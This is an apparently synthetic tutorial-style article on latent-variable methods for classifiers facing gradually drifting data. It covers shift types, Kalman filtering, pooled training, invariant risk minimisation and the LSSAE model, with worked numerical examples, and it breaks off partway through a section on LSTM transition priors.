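# Latent-variable models for generalising to gradually drifting data

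## Prediction when the data drift from one period to the next

A classifier learns from labelled examples how to label new inputs. It is trained on past data and applied to later data, and in many applications the data change gradually in between. Latent-variable models for drifting data treat this change as a hidden quantity. They estimate it for each past period, learn how it evolves from one period to the next, and use this to predict its value in periods with no data yet.

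American high-school yearbooks are a convenient example of drift because the format of the photographs barely changes over the decades, while the faces do. Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015), in *A Century of Portraits*, collected 37,921 front-facing portraits from 1905 to 2013, from 115 schools in 26 states. Smiles widen quickly up to the 1950s, dip in the 1960s and then widen again, and the finger waves of the 1930s give way to pin curls, then to the bob and the "winged" flip. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, trained a classifier to predict a student's gender from the portraits taken between 1930 and 1970. Its accuracy was 98.0% on held-out portraits from those years, but averaged 79.5% on portraits taken after 1970 and was 63.1% in the worst later period. Elapsed time alone is a poor measure of how far the data have moved, since the classifiers in this benchmark did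 better on 1991–1996 than on 1981–1986.

### Kinds of shift

A domain is the data of one period, which the methods treat as a sample from a single distribution $P_t(x,y)$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. That distribution factors in two ways,

$$P_t(x,y) = P_t(x)\,P_t(y\mid x) = P_t(y)\,P_t(x\mid y),$$

and the usual kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

- **Covariate shift** is a change in $P(x)$ while $P(y\mid x)$ stays put. A car's camera records more dark scenes as winter comes, though any given image still shows the same objects.
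- **Concept shift** is a change in $P(y\mid x)$. Bai, Ling and Zhao (2022), in *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks*, give the example of a bank that predicts loan defaults: as society changes, the same income, profession and marital status come to indicate a different risk.
- **Label shift** is a change in $P(y)$ while $P(x\mid y)$ stays put. A disease becomes more common but its symptoms remain the same.

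These kinds of shift overlap more than the list suggests. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. Someone with the symptom has about a 7% chance of having the disease if 1% of patients are sick, and about a 47% chance if 10% are. Label shift alone has therefore changed $P(y\mid x)$. In *Generalizing to Evolving Domains with Latent Structure-Aware Sequential Autoencoder*, Qin, Wang and Li (2022) in effect treat label shift as a form of concept shift. Their example of concept shift is a disease whose incidence in some group changes as treatment and prevention improve.

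The kind of shift also depends on which features the classifier uses. Ginosar and colleagues found that women smiled more than men throughout the century, and that the smiles of both widened over time. A cut-off on smile width that separated men from women in the 1930s would probably label more men as women by the 1950s. For a classifier that uses only smile width, this is concept shift, even if a person looking at the whole portrait could tell men from women as easily as before.

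Authors use the term "concept drift" differently. It often means any change in the joint distribution, which is how Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) define it in presenting their method, *FreKoo++*.

### The task

Qin and colleagues state the problem as follows. The learner receives $T$ source domains in time order, each with labelled examples $\{(x_{t,i}, y_{t,i})\}_{i=1}^{n_t}$. It must then classify inputs from $M$ later target domains, $T+1$ to $T+M$, and no data from those domains, labelled or unlabelled, enter the training. Consecutive domains lie close together:

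$$0 \le d(P_t, P_{t+1}) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $d$ is some measure of the distance between distributions. Researchers call the task evolving domain generalisation or temporal domain generalisation.

The bound limits the size of each step but not its direction, so a distribution that wanders at random in small steps satisfies it but gives no trend to extrapolate. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Domain Generalization*, illustrate the missing condition with two sequences. After 100, 202 and 301, one expects something near 400, but after −20, 1300 and 4, there is no sensible guess. To formalise this, they take the single mapping that best turns each domain into the next and measure how far each predicted domain is from the real one. If that error differs by at most $\lambda$ between any two domains, the environment is "$\lambda$-consistent". Data that move fast but always in the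 same way can therefore have a smaller $\lambda$ than data that move slowly but erratically. *Foresee What You Will Learn* (2023) likewise assumes that one transformation turns every domain into the next, and gives tomorrow's stock market as a case where prediction is extremely hard.

Versions of the task differ in how far ahead the model must predict. *Training for the Future* (Nasery, Thakur and colleagues, 2021) considers organisations that retrain a model regularly, for example every 48 hours, and need it to work only until the next retraining. The paper therefore tests on one future period and makes no claims about distant ones. Yu and colleagues also consider the case where domains arrive at irregular times and the model must predict for an arbitrary later date.

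Researchers also have to decide where one domain ends and the next begins, because the data seldom have clear boundaries. Qin and colleagues divided the yearbook portraits into 34 domains. The hospital records in *Wild-Time* are grouped into three-year blocks only because privacy rules obscure the admission dates. As Yu and colleagues point out, the data within such a block may be uneven, so treating each period as a single distribution is an approximation.

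### Neighbouring problems

Several established problems look similar but allow the learner different information.

| Setting | Data from the prediction period | Use of time order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary domain generalisation | None | None: the domains form an unordered set |
| Domain adaptation | Usually unlabelled inputs | Only in "continuous" or "evolving" variants |
| Online learning | Labels keep arriving, and the model keeps updating | Yes |
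| Evolving domain generalisation | None | Yes |

Ordinary domain generalisation might involve training on photographs, sketches and paintings and testing on cartoons, domains that have no natural order. Wang and colleagues ran several such methods on images of digits, with each domain rotated 15° further than the last. Accuracy dropped at the two ends of the range, 0° and 75°. The methods could interpolate between angles they had seen but extrapolated poorly beyond them, and predicting a future period always requires extrapolation.

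Adaptation and online learning handle drift by using the new data, which is the better approach when they are available. *Learning Future Classifiers without Additional Data* (Kumagai and Iwata, 2016) describes a case where they are not. Antivirus vendors send out frequent updates, but a computer kept offline cannot receive them, and malware can still reach it on a USB stick. Its classifier therefore has to detect malware written after the classifier was trained.

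The task also differs from ordinary time-series forecasting, which follows one quantity, such as a temperature, through successive readings. Here each period brings different students or different emails, and Nasery and colleagues note that no single instance has a history to extend. Only the distribution, or the classifier that fits it, has a history, and neither is directly observable.

### Latent variables and the variational autoencoder

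A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain the data but that nobody observes. In a model of portraits, $z$ might stand for some mixture of pose, lighting and hairstyle. The model describes how data arise in two stages, first $z$ and then the image $x$ given $z$:

$$p(x,z) = p(z)\,p(x\mid z).$$

The distribution $p(z)$ is the prior: which values of $z$ are plausible before anyone sees the image. The posterior gives the plausible values afterwards, by Bayes' rule:

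$$p(z\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid z)\,p(z)}{p(x)}.$$

The trouble is the denominator. It adds up the contributions of every possible $z$, and when $p(x\mid z)$ is a neural network there is generally no way to compute that sum exactly. The standard remedy is to choose a simpler distribution $q$, often a Gaussian, and fit it to the posterior. This requires a measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

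$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\!\left[\log \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between $q$ and $p$ is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For two Gaussians of variance 1 whose means lie a distance $m$ apart, it equals $m^2/2$. It is not a true distance, because swapping $q$ and $p$ generally changes its value.

Kingma and Welling put these pieces together in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), which introduced the variational autoencoder. One neural network, the encoder, takes an input $x$ and outputs the approximate posterior $q(z\mid x)$. Another, the decoder, takes a value of $z$ and tries to reproduce $x$. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

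$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation is large when the decoder can rebuild the input from $z$. The KL term keeps the encoder's output close to the prior. Kingma and Welling take both the prior and the approximate posterior to be Gaussian, as the tutorial *From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020) explains. The whole expression is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, called the "evidence lower bound" or ELBO. *Decision-Making with Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2020) gives the gap between the ELBO and $\log p(x)$ as the KL divergence from $q(z\mid x)$ to the true posterior.

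### Drift as a hidden state

In this basic form the autoencoder has no notion of time. It treats the examples as independent draws from one distribution and uses the same prior for all of them. A drift model changes that. Nobody writes the prevailing fashion of 1962 beside each portrait as a number, but the portraits of 1962 contain evidence about it, and estimating an unseen quantity from evidence is what posterior inference does. So the model gives each period a latent state $z_t$ and replaces the fixed prior with a transition prior, $p(z_t \mid z_{<t})$, which describes how the state tends to follow from its earlier values. Prediction for the next period then takes the form

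$$p(z_{T+1}\mid D_{1:T}) = \int p(z_{T+1}\mid z_{1:T})\;p(z_{1:T}\mid D_{1:T})\;dz_{1:T},$$

where $D_{1:T}$ is all the source data. Training supplies $p(z_{1:T}\mid D_{1:T})$, the estimate of the past states, and the transition prior moves that estimate one step on. Bai and colleagues write the same equation with the weights of a neural network in place of $z$. Qin and colleagues instead let the states describe the inputs and the labels, next to a further variable that stays fixed over time.

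A simpler method, giving an ordinary classifier the date as an extra input, can fail to predict the next period, as Nasery and colleagues showed with a small artificial example. The data have a binary label and a set of binary features. One feature agrees with the label 60%, 70% and 80% of the time in periods 0, 1 and 2, and on the same trend would agree 90% of the time in period 3. Another agrees 60% of the time throughout. Each of the rest agrees 99% of the time in exactly one period and is noise in all others. A network that received the date and was trained in the usual way on periods 0 to 2 scored 99% on them but 49.5% on period 3, slightly worse than chance, because in each period it had relied on whichever feature worked then. Keeping the weights constant over time gave 47.4%. A training loss that let the weights change, but favoured nearly linear changes over short stretches of time,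 raised the score to 70.9%.

The example shows what the transition prior is for, even though that loss is not a latent-variable method. With only a few periods, something has to limit how freely the model may change between them without forbidding change. *Learning Non-Linear Dynamics of Decision Boundaries for Maintaining Classification Performance* (Kumagai and Iwata, 2017) puts a prior with adjustable settings on each classifier weight. The settings range from constant weights, which amounts to pooling all the data and ignoring the dates, to a separate, unrelated classifier for each period. Fitting the settings to the data picks a point in between. The model also attaches a variance to each future weight, so a prediction can be less confident where the drift is harder to foresee.

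### Origins

Earlier work on concept drift focused for a long time on adapting models as the data changed. By the early 2000s, researchers had methods that gave old examples less weight, trained only on a recent window, or combined several classifiers and favoured those that suited the latest data. All of these methods need a continuing supply of new examples.

Kumagai and Iwata (2016) forecast future classifiers by treating the weights of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, as a hidden time series in which each value depends linearly on the few before it. They credit Lampert (2015) with an earlier method that predicted the future distribution of the data rather than the classifier. In one synthetic test, two classes revolve slowly around a circle, with ten periods for training and the next ten for testing. The forecast classifiers reached an average AUC of 0.967 (1 is a perfect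 ranking of the two classes, 0.5 is chance). Training on the pooled data gave 0.512, but using only the last training period gave 0.930. The gains over pooled training were much smaller on real data, with 0.925 against 0.915 on an electricity benchmark and 0.852 against 0.850 on chess games, where most of the advantage had disappeared after the fourth step.

The 2017 paper replaced the linear rule with smooth curves. This raised the AUC on a spam benchmark from 0.907 to 0.956, but on the electricity data the curves did slightly worse than the linear rule, 0.921 against 0.926. *Predicting Future Classifiers for Evolving Non-Linear Decision Boundaries* used the same strategy and was intended for embedded sensors, where frequent updates require too many resources.

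The 2016 and 2017 models by Kumagai and Iwata both forecast linear classifiers. Nasery and colleagues extended the problem to general neural networks in 2021. In 2022, Bai and colleagues called the task temporal domain generalisation, while Wang and colleagues and Qin and colleagues called it evolving domain generalisation. Recent papers still use the same test cases. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) trains on yearbook portraits from before 1970 and tests on later ones, and *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) uses rotated digits, now with underlying networks of up to 8 billion parameters. The assumption of smooth, incremental drift also persists. Yu and colleagues object that many real data streams have weekly, seasonal or economic cycles, and that methods built around small steps between neighbouring periods tend to fail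 near the turning points.

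## What goes wrong when a model assumes a fixed environment

The simplest case of drift involves a single number. A hidden value $z_t$ takes a random step in each period, and someone measures it once per period with some noise:

$$z_t = z_{t-1} + \eta_t,\quad \eta_t \sim N(0,q), \qquad\qquad x_t = z_t + \varepsilon_t,\quad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0,r).$$

The variance $q$ sets how fast the value drifts and $r$ sets how noisy the measurements are. For example, $z_t$ could be the average smile width among all the students of year $t$, and $x_t$ the average in a small sample of portraits from that year. Assuming a fixed environment means setting $q=0$. The best estimate of $z$ is then the plain average of all the measurements, old and new.

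### A single drifting number

If $q$ and $r$ are known, the Kalman filter computes the exact posterior for this model. As *Expected Kullback-Leibler-based characterizations of score-driven updates* (2024) sets out, the distribution of the hidden value is Gaussian both before and after each measurement, so the filter only has to keep track of a mean $m$ and a variance $P$. Each period has two steps. The first predicts the new value before the measurement arrives:

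$$m_{t|t-1} = m_{t-1}, \qquad P_{t|t-1} = P_{t-1} + q.$$

The mean stays where it was because the random walk is as likely to go up as down. The variance grows by $q$ because the value has taken another step. The second step uses the measurement:

$$K_t = \frac{P_{t|t-1}}{P_{t|t-1}+r}, \qquad m_t = m_{t|t-1} + K_t\,(x_t - m_{t|t-1}), \qquad P_t = (1-K_t)\,P_{t|t-1}.$$

The quantity $K_t$ is the Kalman gain. A gain of 0.5 moves the estimate halfway from the prediction to the measurement. The gain is high when the prediction is uncertain compared with the measurement, and low when the measurement is noisier.

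With $q=1$, $r=2$ and no knowledge of $z$ at the start, the filter settles within a few periods:

| Period | Variance before the measurement | Gain | Variance after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.524 | 1.048 |
| 4 | 2.048 | 0.506 | 1.012 |
| Long run | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The long-run gain depends only on the ratio $\rho = q/r$. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) derives it as

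$$K = \frac{-\rho + \sqrt{\rho^2 + 4\rho}}{2},$$

which is 0.5 for $\rho = 0.5$. The estimate is then a weighted average in which the latest measurement counts for a half, the one before it for a quarter, the next for an eighth and so on. The gain therefore fixes how long the filter remembers. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) converts it into a time constant of $-1/\ln(1-K)$ periods, here about 1.4.

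Now suppose that the same data go to a model with $q=0$. Its gain is $1/t$ and its variance is $r/t$, so after 100 measurements it gives a variance of 0.02. To find its real error, consider the step that $z$ took in period $s$. The first $s-1$ measurements came before that step, so the average misses a share $(s-1)/n$ of it. Adding up the squares of these missing shares, the expected squared error in the current value of $z$ is

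$$\frac{r}{n} + \frac{q}{n^2}\sum_{s=2}^{n}(s-1)^2 \;=\; \frac{r}{n} + \frac{q\,(n-1)(2n-1)}{6n}.$$

For $n=100$ this is $0.02 + 32.84$, or about 32.9, compared with 1 for the Kalman filter. The typical error is about 40 times the standard deviation that the model gives, and the model's 95% interval contains the true value only about 4% of the time. If $r$ were estimated from the data, the drift would make the measurements look noisier, but the variance that the model gives would still be only about 0.19.

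The fixed assumption is harmless when the drift is slow enough. With $q=0.0001$ and everything else unchanged, the plain average and the filter have almost the same error after 100 measurements:

| $q$ | Measurements | Variance given by the fixed model | Its real squared error | Squared error of the Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.02 | 32.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.0233 | 0.0232 |
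| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.0353 | 0.0141 |

At this point the filter is close to a plain average. Its gain at the hundredth measurement is 0.0116, compared with 0.01 for the average, and is still falling towards its long-run value of 0.0070. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* likewise finds that the filter takes longest to settle when $q$ is tiny.

The last row shows that "slow enough" depends on the length of the record. As $n$ grows, the fixed model's error from noise shrinks like $r/n$, while its error from drift grows like $qn/3$. The two are equal at about $n=\sqrt{3r/q}$, which is about 245 measurements for $q=0.0001$ and two or three for $q=1$. Beyond that point, more data make the plain average worse, even though its stated variance keeps falling.

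Most of the damage comes from old data, so averaging only recent measurements works fairly well and is simpler than the filter. With $q=1$, averaging the last three gives an expected squared error of 1.22. The filter's error of 1 is the best possible, but it assumes that the correct $q$ and $r$ are known, and with real data these have to be estimated too.

### Why pooling learns an average boundary

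For a classifier, the counterpart of setting $q=0$ is to put the examples from all periods into one training set and minimise the average loss:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{P_t}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or ordinary training. It has no term for the order of the periods, so shuffling them would give the same classifier.

Suppose the inputs are points spread evenly in all directions around the origin, and a straight line through the origin separates the two classes. An arrow perpendicular to the line points to the positive side and turns by 18° each period. A classifier whose arrow is off by an angle $\delta$ mislabels a fraction $\delta/180°$ of the points.

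In an example with five training periods, the arrows point at 0°, 18°, 36°, 54° and 72°. Within each period, a straight line separates the classes perfectly. The pooled classifier uses the middle direction, 36°, and mislabels 12% of the training points. In the next period, the true arrow is at 90° and the pooled classifier mislabels 30%. A classifier trained on the fifth period alone would mislabel 10%, and one that continued the rotation would make no errors.

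A larger network trained on the same pool would do no better. Points in the wedge that the boundary has swept across are labelled positive in some periods and negative in others. The input contains nothing that distinguishes these cases, so the best any classifier can do is choose the more common label at each point, which in this example gives the 36° line again.

Pooling data from all periods can produce a classifier that does far worse than guessing on future data. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* uses a test, Rotating 2-Moons, in which two crescent-shaped classes turn by 18° per period, with 15 periods for training and the next five held out. Applying the same schedule to the straight boundary turns its arrow from 0° to 252° over the training periods. The arrows in the first five training periods are then opposite to those in the last five, so their labels contradict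 each other at every point and cancel. This leaves the middle five to determine the pooled classifier's direction, which is 126°. In the five future periods it mislabels between 80% and 100% of the points, 88% on average. Testing on held-out points from the training periods would not reveal this, since the classifier labels about 63% of those correctly. A classifier trained on the fifteenth period alone would mislabel 10% of the points in the first future period and 50% in the fifth. On the crescents, the paper's method, which models the rotation, is more than 97% accurate in the future periods.

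These figures depend on concept shift. Under pure covariate shift, the same rule holds in every period, and a sufficiently flexible classifier trained on the pooled data can learn it. More winters of camera footage, for example, only add more dark scenes. Pooling is then sensible, at least until the inputs move into a region that no training period covered.

### Keeping only what is stable

Many methods for ordinary domain generalisation accept that some relations in the data change, and try to base the classifier on those that do not. The hope is that a relation that held in every training domain will also hold in the next one. The best-known version is *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), usually shortened to IRM. It splits the classifier into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ on top of them. The representation is invariant if one and the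 same $w$ is the best possible in every training domain. Among the representations that satisfy this, IRM looks for the one with the lowest total risk, meaning expected loss:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{t} R_t(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_t(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } t.$$

This is hard to solve directly because each constraint is itself an optimisation problem. In practice, IRM adds a penalty to the ordinary loss that measures how steeply the risk in each domain changes with $w$. This slope is zero in any domain where $w$ is optimal.

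In the artificial data of Nasery and colleagues, an invariance constraint is meant to reject the features that work in only one period and keep the one that is equally reliable throughout. But it would probably also reject the feature that grows steadily more reliable, because the best weight for that feature changes between periods. In the next period, a classifier that used only the constant feature would be right 60% of the time, while one that used only the rising feature would be right 90% of the time if the trend held.

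The constraint may also fail to separate the stable features from the changing ones. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed data with a set of stable features and $d_e$ changing ones. If the observed input is a linear function of these features, IRM recovers the best stable classifier when there are more than $d_e$ training domains. With $d_e$ domains or fewer, the solution generally relies on changing features as well, because some combination of them looks stable across those domains. Suppose that, for positive examples, two features average 1 and 3 in the first period and 3 and 1 in the second. Their sum averages 4 in both, so a model trained on only those two periods cannot distinguish it from a truly stable feature.

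The result for non-linear data is worse. A classifier can satisfy the IRM penalty almost perfectly and match the best stable classifier on nearly all the training data, yet behave like the pooled classifier on inputs far from the training domains. If the relation between the changing features and the label reverses strongly enough, it mislabels nearly everything. The result shows only that such a classifier exists. Training need not produce it, but the penalty does little to prevent it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a future period that has drifted well outside the past range. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that IRM with a linear $w$ can miss the truly invariant predictor even with infinitely many training domains.

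These objections apply to one way of finding stable features. The case for using drifting features has to hold even if a method could separate out the stable ones perfectly.

### The theorem in favour of drifting features

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhancing Evolving Domain Generalization through Dynamic Latent Representations* that a classifier should use both stable and drifting features. They introduce MISTS, which learns the two together and tries to keep them separate. A theorem about an idealised version of the problem motivates the method.

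In that version, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each example has stable features $z_c$ and drifting features $z_t$, with

$$z_c \sim N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_t \sim N(y\,\mu_t,\ \sigma_t^2 I).$$

The mean $\mu_c$ is the same in all periods, while $\mu_t$ follows from its own past values. The observed input is some function of $z_c$ and $z_t$ that loses no information. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that $y=+1$ are

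$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid z_c,z_t)}{P(y=-1\mid z_c,z_t)} = \frac{2\mu_c^\top z_c}{\sigma_c^2} + \frac{2\mu_t^\top z_t}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

The best stable classifier keeps the first term and drops the second. The theorem shows that in any given period $t$, some classifier using both $z_c$ and $z_t$ has a lower risk than the best one using $z_c$ alone.

The formal version in the appendix concerns logistic regression. The label is $+1$ with probability $\sigma(\beta^\top z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $z$ contains all the features. A classifier that uses the same coefficients but omits some of the features has strictly higher expected logistic loss than the full classifier. The full classifier gives the true probability for every input, which minimises expected loss. The reduced classifier gives a different probability whenever the omitted terms are not zero, so its expected loss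 is higher on those inputs.

Several assumptions do the work here:

- Each feature contributes something to the label, and none is a linear combination of the others.
- The classifier sees $z_c$ and $z_t$ themselves, so the learner has already recovered them from the input.
- For the plain error rate, as opposed to logistic loss, the omitted terms must sometimes be large enough to reverse the decision. Gaussian features always satisfy this unless $\mu_t=0$.
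- The coefficients on $z_t$ are the right ones for period $t$. In the Gaussian model they are $2\mu_t/\sigma_t^2$, so the present state of the drifting feature has to be known.

The last assumption matters most because, in evolving domain generalisation, the learner has no data from period $t$ and must predict $\mu_t$. The theorem proves that a better classifier exists, but it does not show how to find that classifier from earlier periods, nor does it bound the effect of errors in predicting $\mu_t$.

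The formal statement in Xie and colleagues' paper is nearly word for word a lemma that Rosenfeld and colleagues proved in 2020 and used as a warning. Relying on changing features lowers the risk in the training domains, so training favours a classifier that does so, and that classifier fails when the features change. Both uses of the lemma are valid because Rosenfeld and colleagues allow the next domain to be anything, whereas Xie and colleagues assume that it continues a pattern.

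The experiments support the theorem only loosely. On rotated digits, accuracy in the future periods was 47.5% with both kinds of feature, 45.7% with only the stable ones and 10.2% with only the drifting ones, which is about chance for ten digits. In the theorem's model, any drifting feature that helps would also predict the label on its own. The drifting features learned here may encode something like the angle of rotation, which does not identify the digit but helps in interpreting the other features. That would be a good reason to keep them, but a different one from the theorem's.

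Qin and colleagues had taken an intermediate approach two years earlier. Their classifier uses only the stable features of the input, but a second drifting variable lets the rule connecting those features to the label change over time.

### What a wrong forecast costs

The argument for relying on stable features is that leaving out a drifting feature increases the error by a limited amount, while forecasting it wrongly can increase the error much more. To quantify this with the Gaussian model, suppose there is one stable and one drifting feature, both with variance 1, and let $\mu_c=1$. Using the stable feature alone gives an error rate of 15.9% in every period. Suppose extrapolating the past trend gives $\mu_t=1$ for the next period. The table gives the error rates for various true values of $\mu_t$.

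| True $\mu_t$ | Stable feature only | Both, $\mu_t$ known | Both, $\mu_t$ forecast as exactly 1 | Both, $\mu_t$ forecast as 1 with variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 13.2% | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 24.0% | 18.6% |
| −0.5 | 15.9% | 13.2% | 36.2% | 25.1% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 7.9% | 50.0% | 32.7% |

The third column shows the theorem's case, where $\mu_t$ is known. The drifting feature never hurts, and it is as useful when its relation to the label has reversed as when it has not. In the fourth column, the classifier treats a forecast of $\mu_t$ as certain. A correct forecast halves the error rate, but the classifier does worse than the stable one when the true mean is below about 0.41, and it is no better than chance at $\mu_t=-1$.

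Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, prove a general form of this reply for linear regression. They split the coefficients that relate the inputs to the outcome into a part that stays constant over time and a part that changes. If the changing part could take any value in the next period and no recent data are available, the constant part alone gives the best worst-case predictions. It is also "never harmful", meaning it never does worse than ignoring the inputs and predicting the same value every time. Both results assume that the coefficients will vary in future only in the directions in which they varied in the past.

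In one of their examples, the coefficient for one direction of the inputs falls steadily from 3 to 1 over the training data, then moves between 1 and −1.5. Pooled regression would estimate it as roughly 2, its past average. An estimate of 2 is worse than 0 whenever the true value is below 1, so the pooled estimate would be worse than ignoring that direction for almost all of the test period. Extending the downward trend would work better for a while but would miss the later movements.

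The worst case is a severe standard, however. It ignores everything that the past says about which values of $\mu_t$ are likely, and the whole task presupposes that the past says something. The last column of the table uses this information more carefully. It treats the forecast as a distribution, with mean 1 and variance $s^2=1$, in the same way that the Kalman filter attaches a variance to its prediction. The coefficient on the drifting feature then becomes

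$$\frac{2\,m}{\sigma_t^2 + s^2}$$

instead of $2m/\sigma_t^2$, where $m$ is the forecast mean. With these numbers it is half as large. The classifier gives up about one percentage point when the forecast is right and saves 17 when the relation has reversed. If $\mu_t$ really does vary around the forecast with variance 1, the average error rate is 11.0%, compared with 12.4% for the forecast treated as certain and 15.9% for the stable feature alone. As $s^2$ grows, the coefficient goes to zero and the classifier turns into the stable one.

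So a drifting feature is worth using on average even when the forecast is poor, provided that the model's uncertainty about it is realistic. This condition is hard to meet. In the random-walk example, a model with the wrong assumption about drift can be off by 40 of its own standard deviations, and an overconfident forecast of $\mu_t$ would bring back the losses in the fourth column.

The drifting feature may also never have been usefully related to the label. *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that has to recognise whether a traffic-camera image contains a vehicle. Most of the training images with vehicles were taken by day and most of those without were taken in the evening or at night, so the model tended to rely on the light. Daylight drifts very predictably, but a good forecast of it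 would not correct this mistake. The paper does not conclude that all drifting features should be discarded, since some of them cause the label and methods that assume a fixed environment miss these.

The trade-off changes once recent labelled data are available, because the changing part can then be estimated directly. The constant part still helps, since it can be estimated from the whole history. One simulation by Lazzaretto and colleagues has ten input variables, seven constant directions, 6,000 past observations and a recent window of 30. Estimating all ten coefficients from the window gives a prediction error on the order of $10/30$, or 0.33, times the noise variance. Estimating seven from the history and three from the window reduces this to about $7/6000 + 3/30$, or 0.10, times the noise variance.

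## Modelling the data with static and drifting latent factors

Neural networks can make a similar split between a constant part and a changing part, using latent variables instead of regression coefficients. Qin and colleagues introduced one such model, the Latent Structure-aware Sequential Autoencoder (LSSAE), in 2022. Its static factor $z^c$ represents what an example shows regardless of its period. Two drifting factors, $z^w_t$ and $z^v_t$, represent the state of the inputs and the state of the labels in period $t$.

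The easiest test case to picture has 19 domains of handwritten digits, each rotated 10° further than the last, from 0° to 180°. (The paper's text gives steps of 15°, but only 10° fits the number of domains and the angles in its results.) The model is trained on 0° to 90°, validated on 100° to 120°, and tested on the unseen target domains from 130° to 180°. $z^c$ should contain the digit's identity and the handwriting style, and $z^w_t$ should contain the angle.

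### How the model generates the data

The joint distribution of the data and the latent variables is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(z^w_t\mid z^w_{<t})\;p(z^v_t\mid z^v_{<t}) \prod_{i=1}^{n_t} p(z^c_{t,i})\;p(x_{t,i}\mid z^c_{t,i},z^w_t)\;p(y_{t,i}\mid z^c_{t,i},z^v_t),$$

where $i$ runs over the examples in a domain.

| Term | What it generates | For the rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| $p(z^w_t\mid z^w_{<t})$ | State of the inputs in period $t$ | The angle |
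| $p(z^v_t\mid z^v_{<t})$ | State of the labels in period $t$ | How common each digit is, which should not change here |
| $p(z^c_{t,i})$ | Static factor of one example | Which digit it is, and the handwriting |
| $p(x_{t,i}\mid z^c_{t,i},z^w_t)$ | The input | The image of that digit at that angle |
| $p(y_{t,i}\mid z^c_{t,i},z^v_t)$ | The label | The name of the digit |

To generate an example for the fourth period, the model draws the period's angle, which should be near 30°. It then draws a static code, perhaps for a slanted 7. The decoder turns the angle and the code into an image of a slanted 7 rotated by that angle. The classifier turns the static code and the label state into the label "7".

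The factor $z^c$ is called static because it is drawn from the same distribution, a standard Gaussian, in every period. Each image still has its own $z^c$, whereas the drifting factors have one value per domain in this formula.

The model also assumes that the two drifting factors are independent. This is harmless for the digits but doubtful for a traffic camera, because nightfall darkens the images and probably also reduces traffic. A model with independent factors cannot use one change to help forecast the other.

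### What different transition priors forecast

The transition prior $p(z^w_t\mid z^w_{<t})$ determines where the model expects the state to go when there are no data. The simplest family of priors comes from the classical Kalman filter, which Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag (2015), in *Deep Kalman Filters*, extended to neural networks. Without outside influences, its transition is

$$z_t = G\,z_{t-1} + \epsilon_t,$$

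with a matrix $G$ and Gaussian noise $\epsilon_t$. Different choices of $G$ give very different forecasts.

- In a **random walk**, $G$ leaves the state where it is, and only the noise moves it.
- In a **mean-reverting process**, $G$ shrinks the state's distance from some long-run level.
- In a **constant-velocity model**, the state contains a position and a speed, and $G$ adds the speed to the position at every step.

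Suppose the digits turn by 10° per step and the last training domain is at 90°. The table gives each model's mean forecasts when it has the correct state at that point. The mean-reverting process moves a fifth of the way towards 45°, the average training angle, at each step. In the last column, $q$ is the variance of the noise added at each step. This noise is added to the speed in the constant-velocity model and to the angle in the other two.

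| Prior | 3 steps on (true angle 120°) | 9 steps on (true angle 180°) | Variance after $k$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 90° | 90° | $kq$ |
| Mean-reverting | 68° | 51° | Levels off at $2.8q$ |
| Constant velocity | 120° | 180° | $q\,k(k-1)(2k-1)/6$ |
| LSTM | Depends on training | Depends on training | Depends on training |

A random walk can represent a steady trend only as noise. Fitting one to these angles gives a noise standard deviation of about 10° per step, which grows to 30° after nine steps. The true angle of 180° is then three standard deviations from the forecast.

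The constant-velocity model forecasts correctly here because the rotation continues. If the digits had stopped turning at 90°, its forecast nine steps later would be wrong by 90°, while the random walk's would be exact. The constant-velocity model also becomes uncertain faster than the others. With noise of 1° per step in the speed, the standard deviation of the angle is 2.2° after three steps and 14.3° after nine.

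A linear transition can also model cycles. If the state is a point on a circle and $G$ rotates it by a fixed angle at each step, the forecast cycles like a seasonal pattern.

LSSAE does not fix the form of the transition in advance. Its priors use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal memory $h_t$ along:

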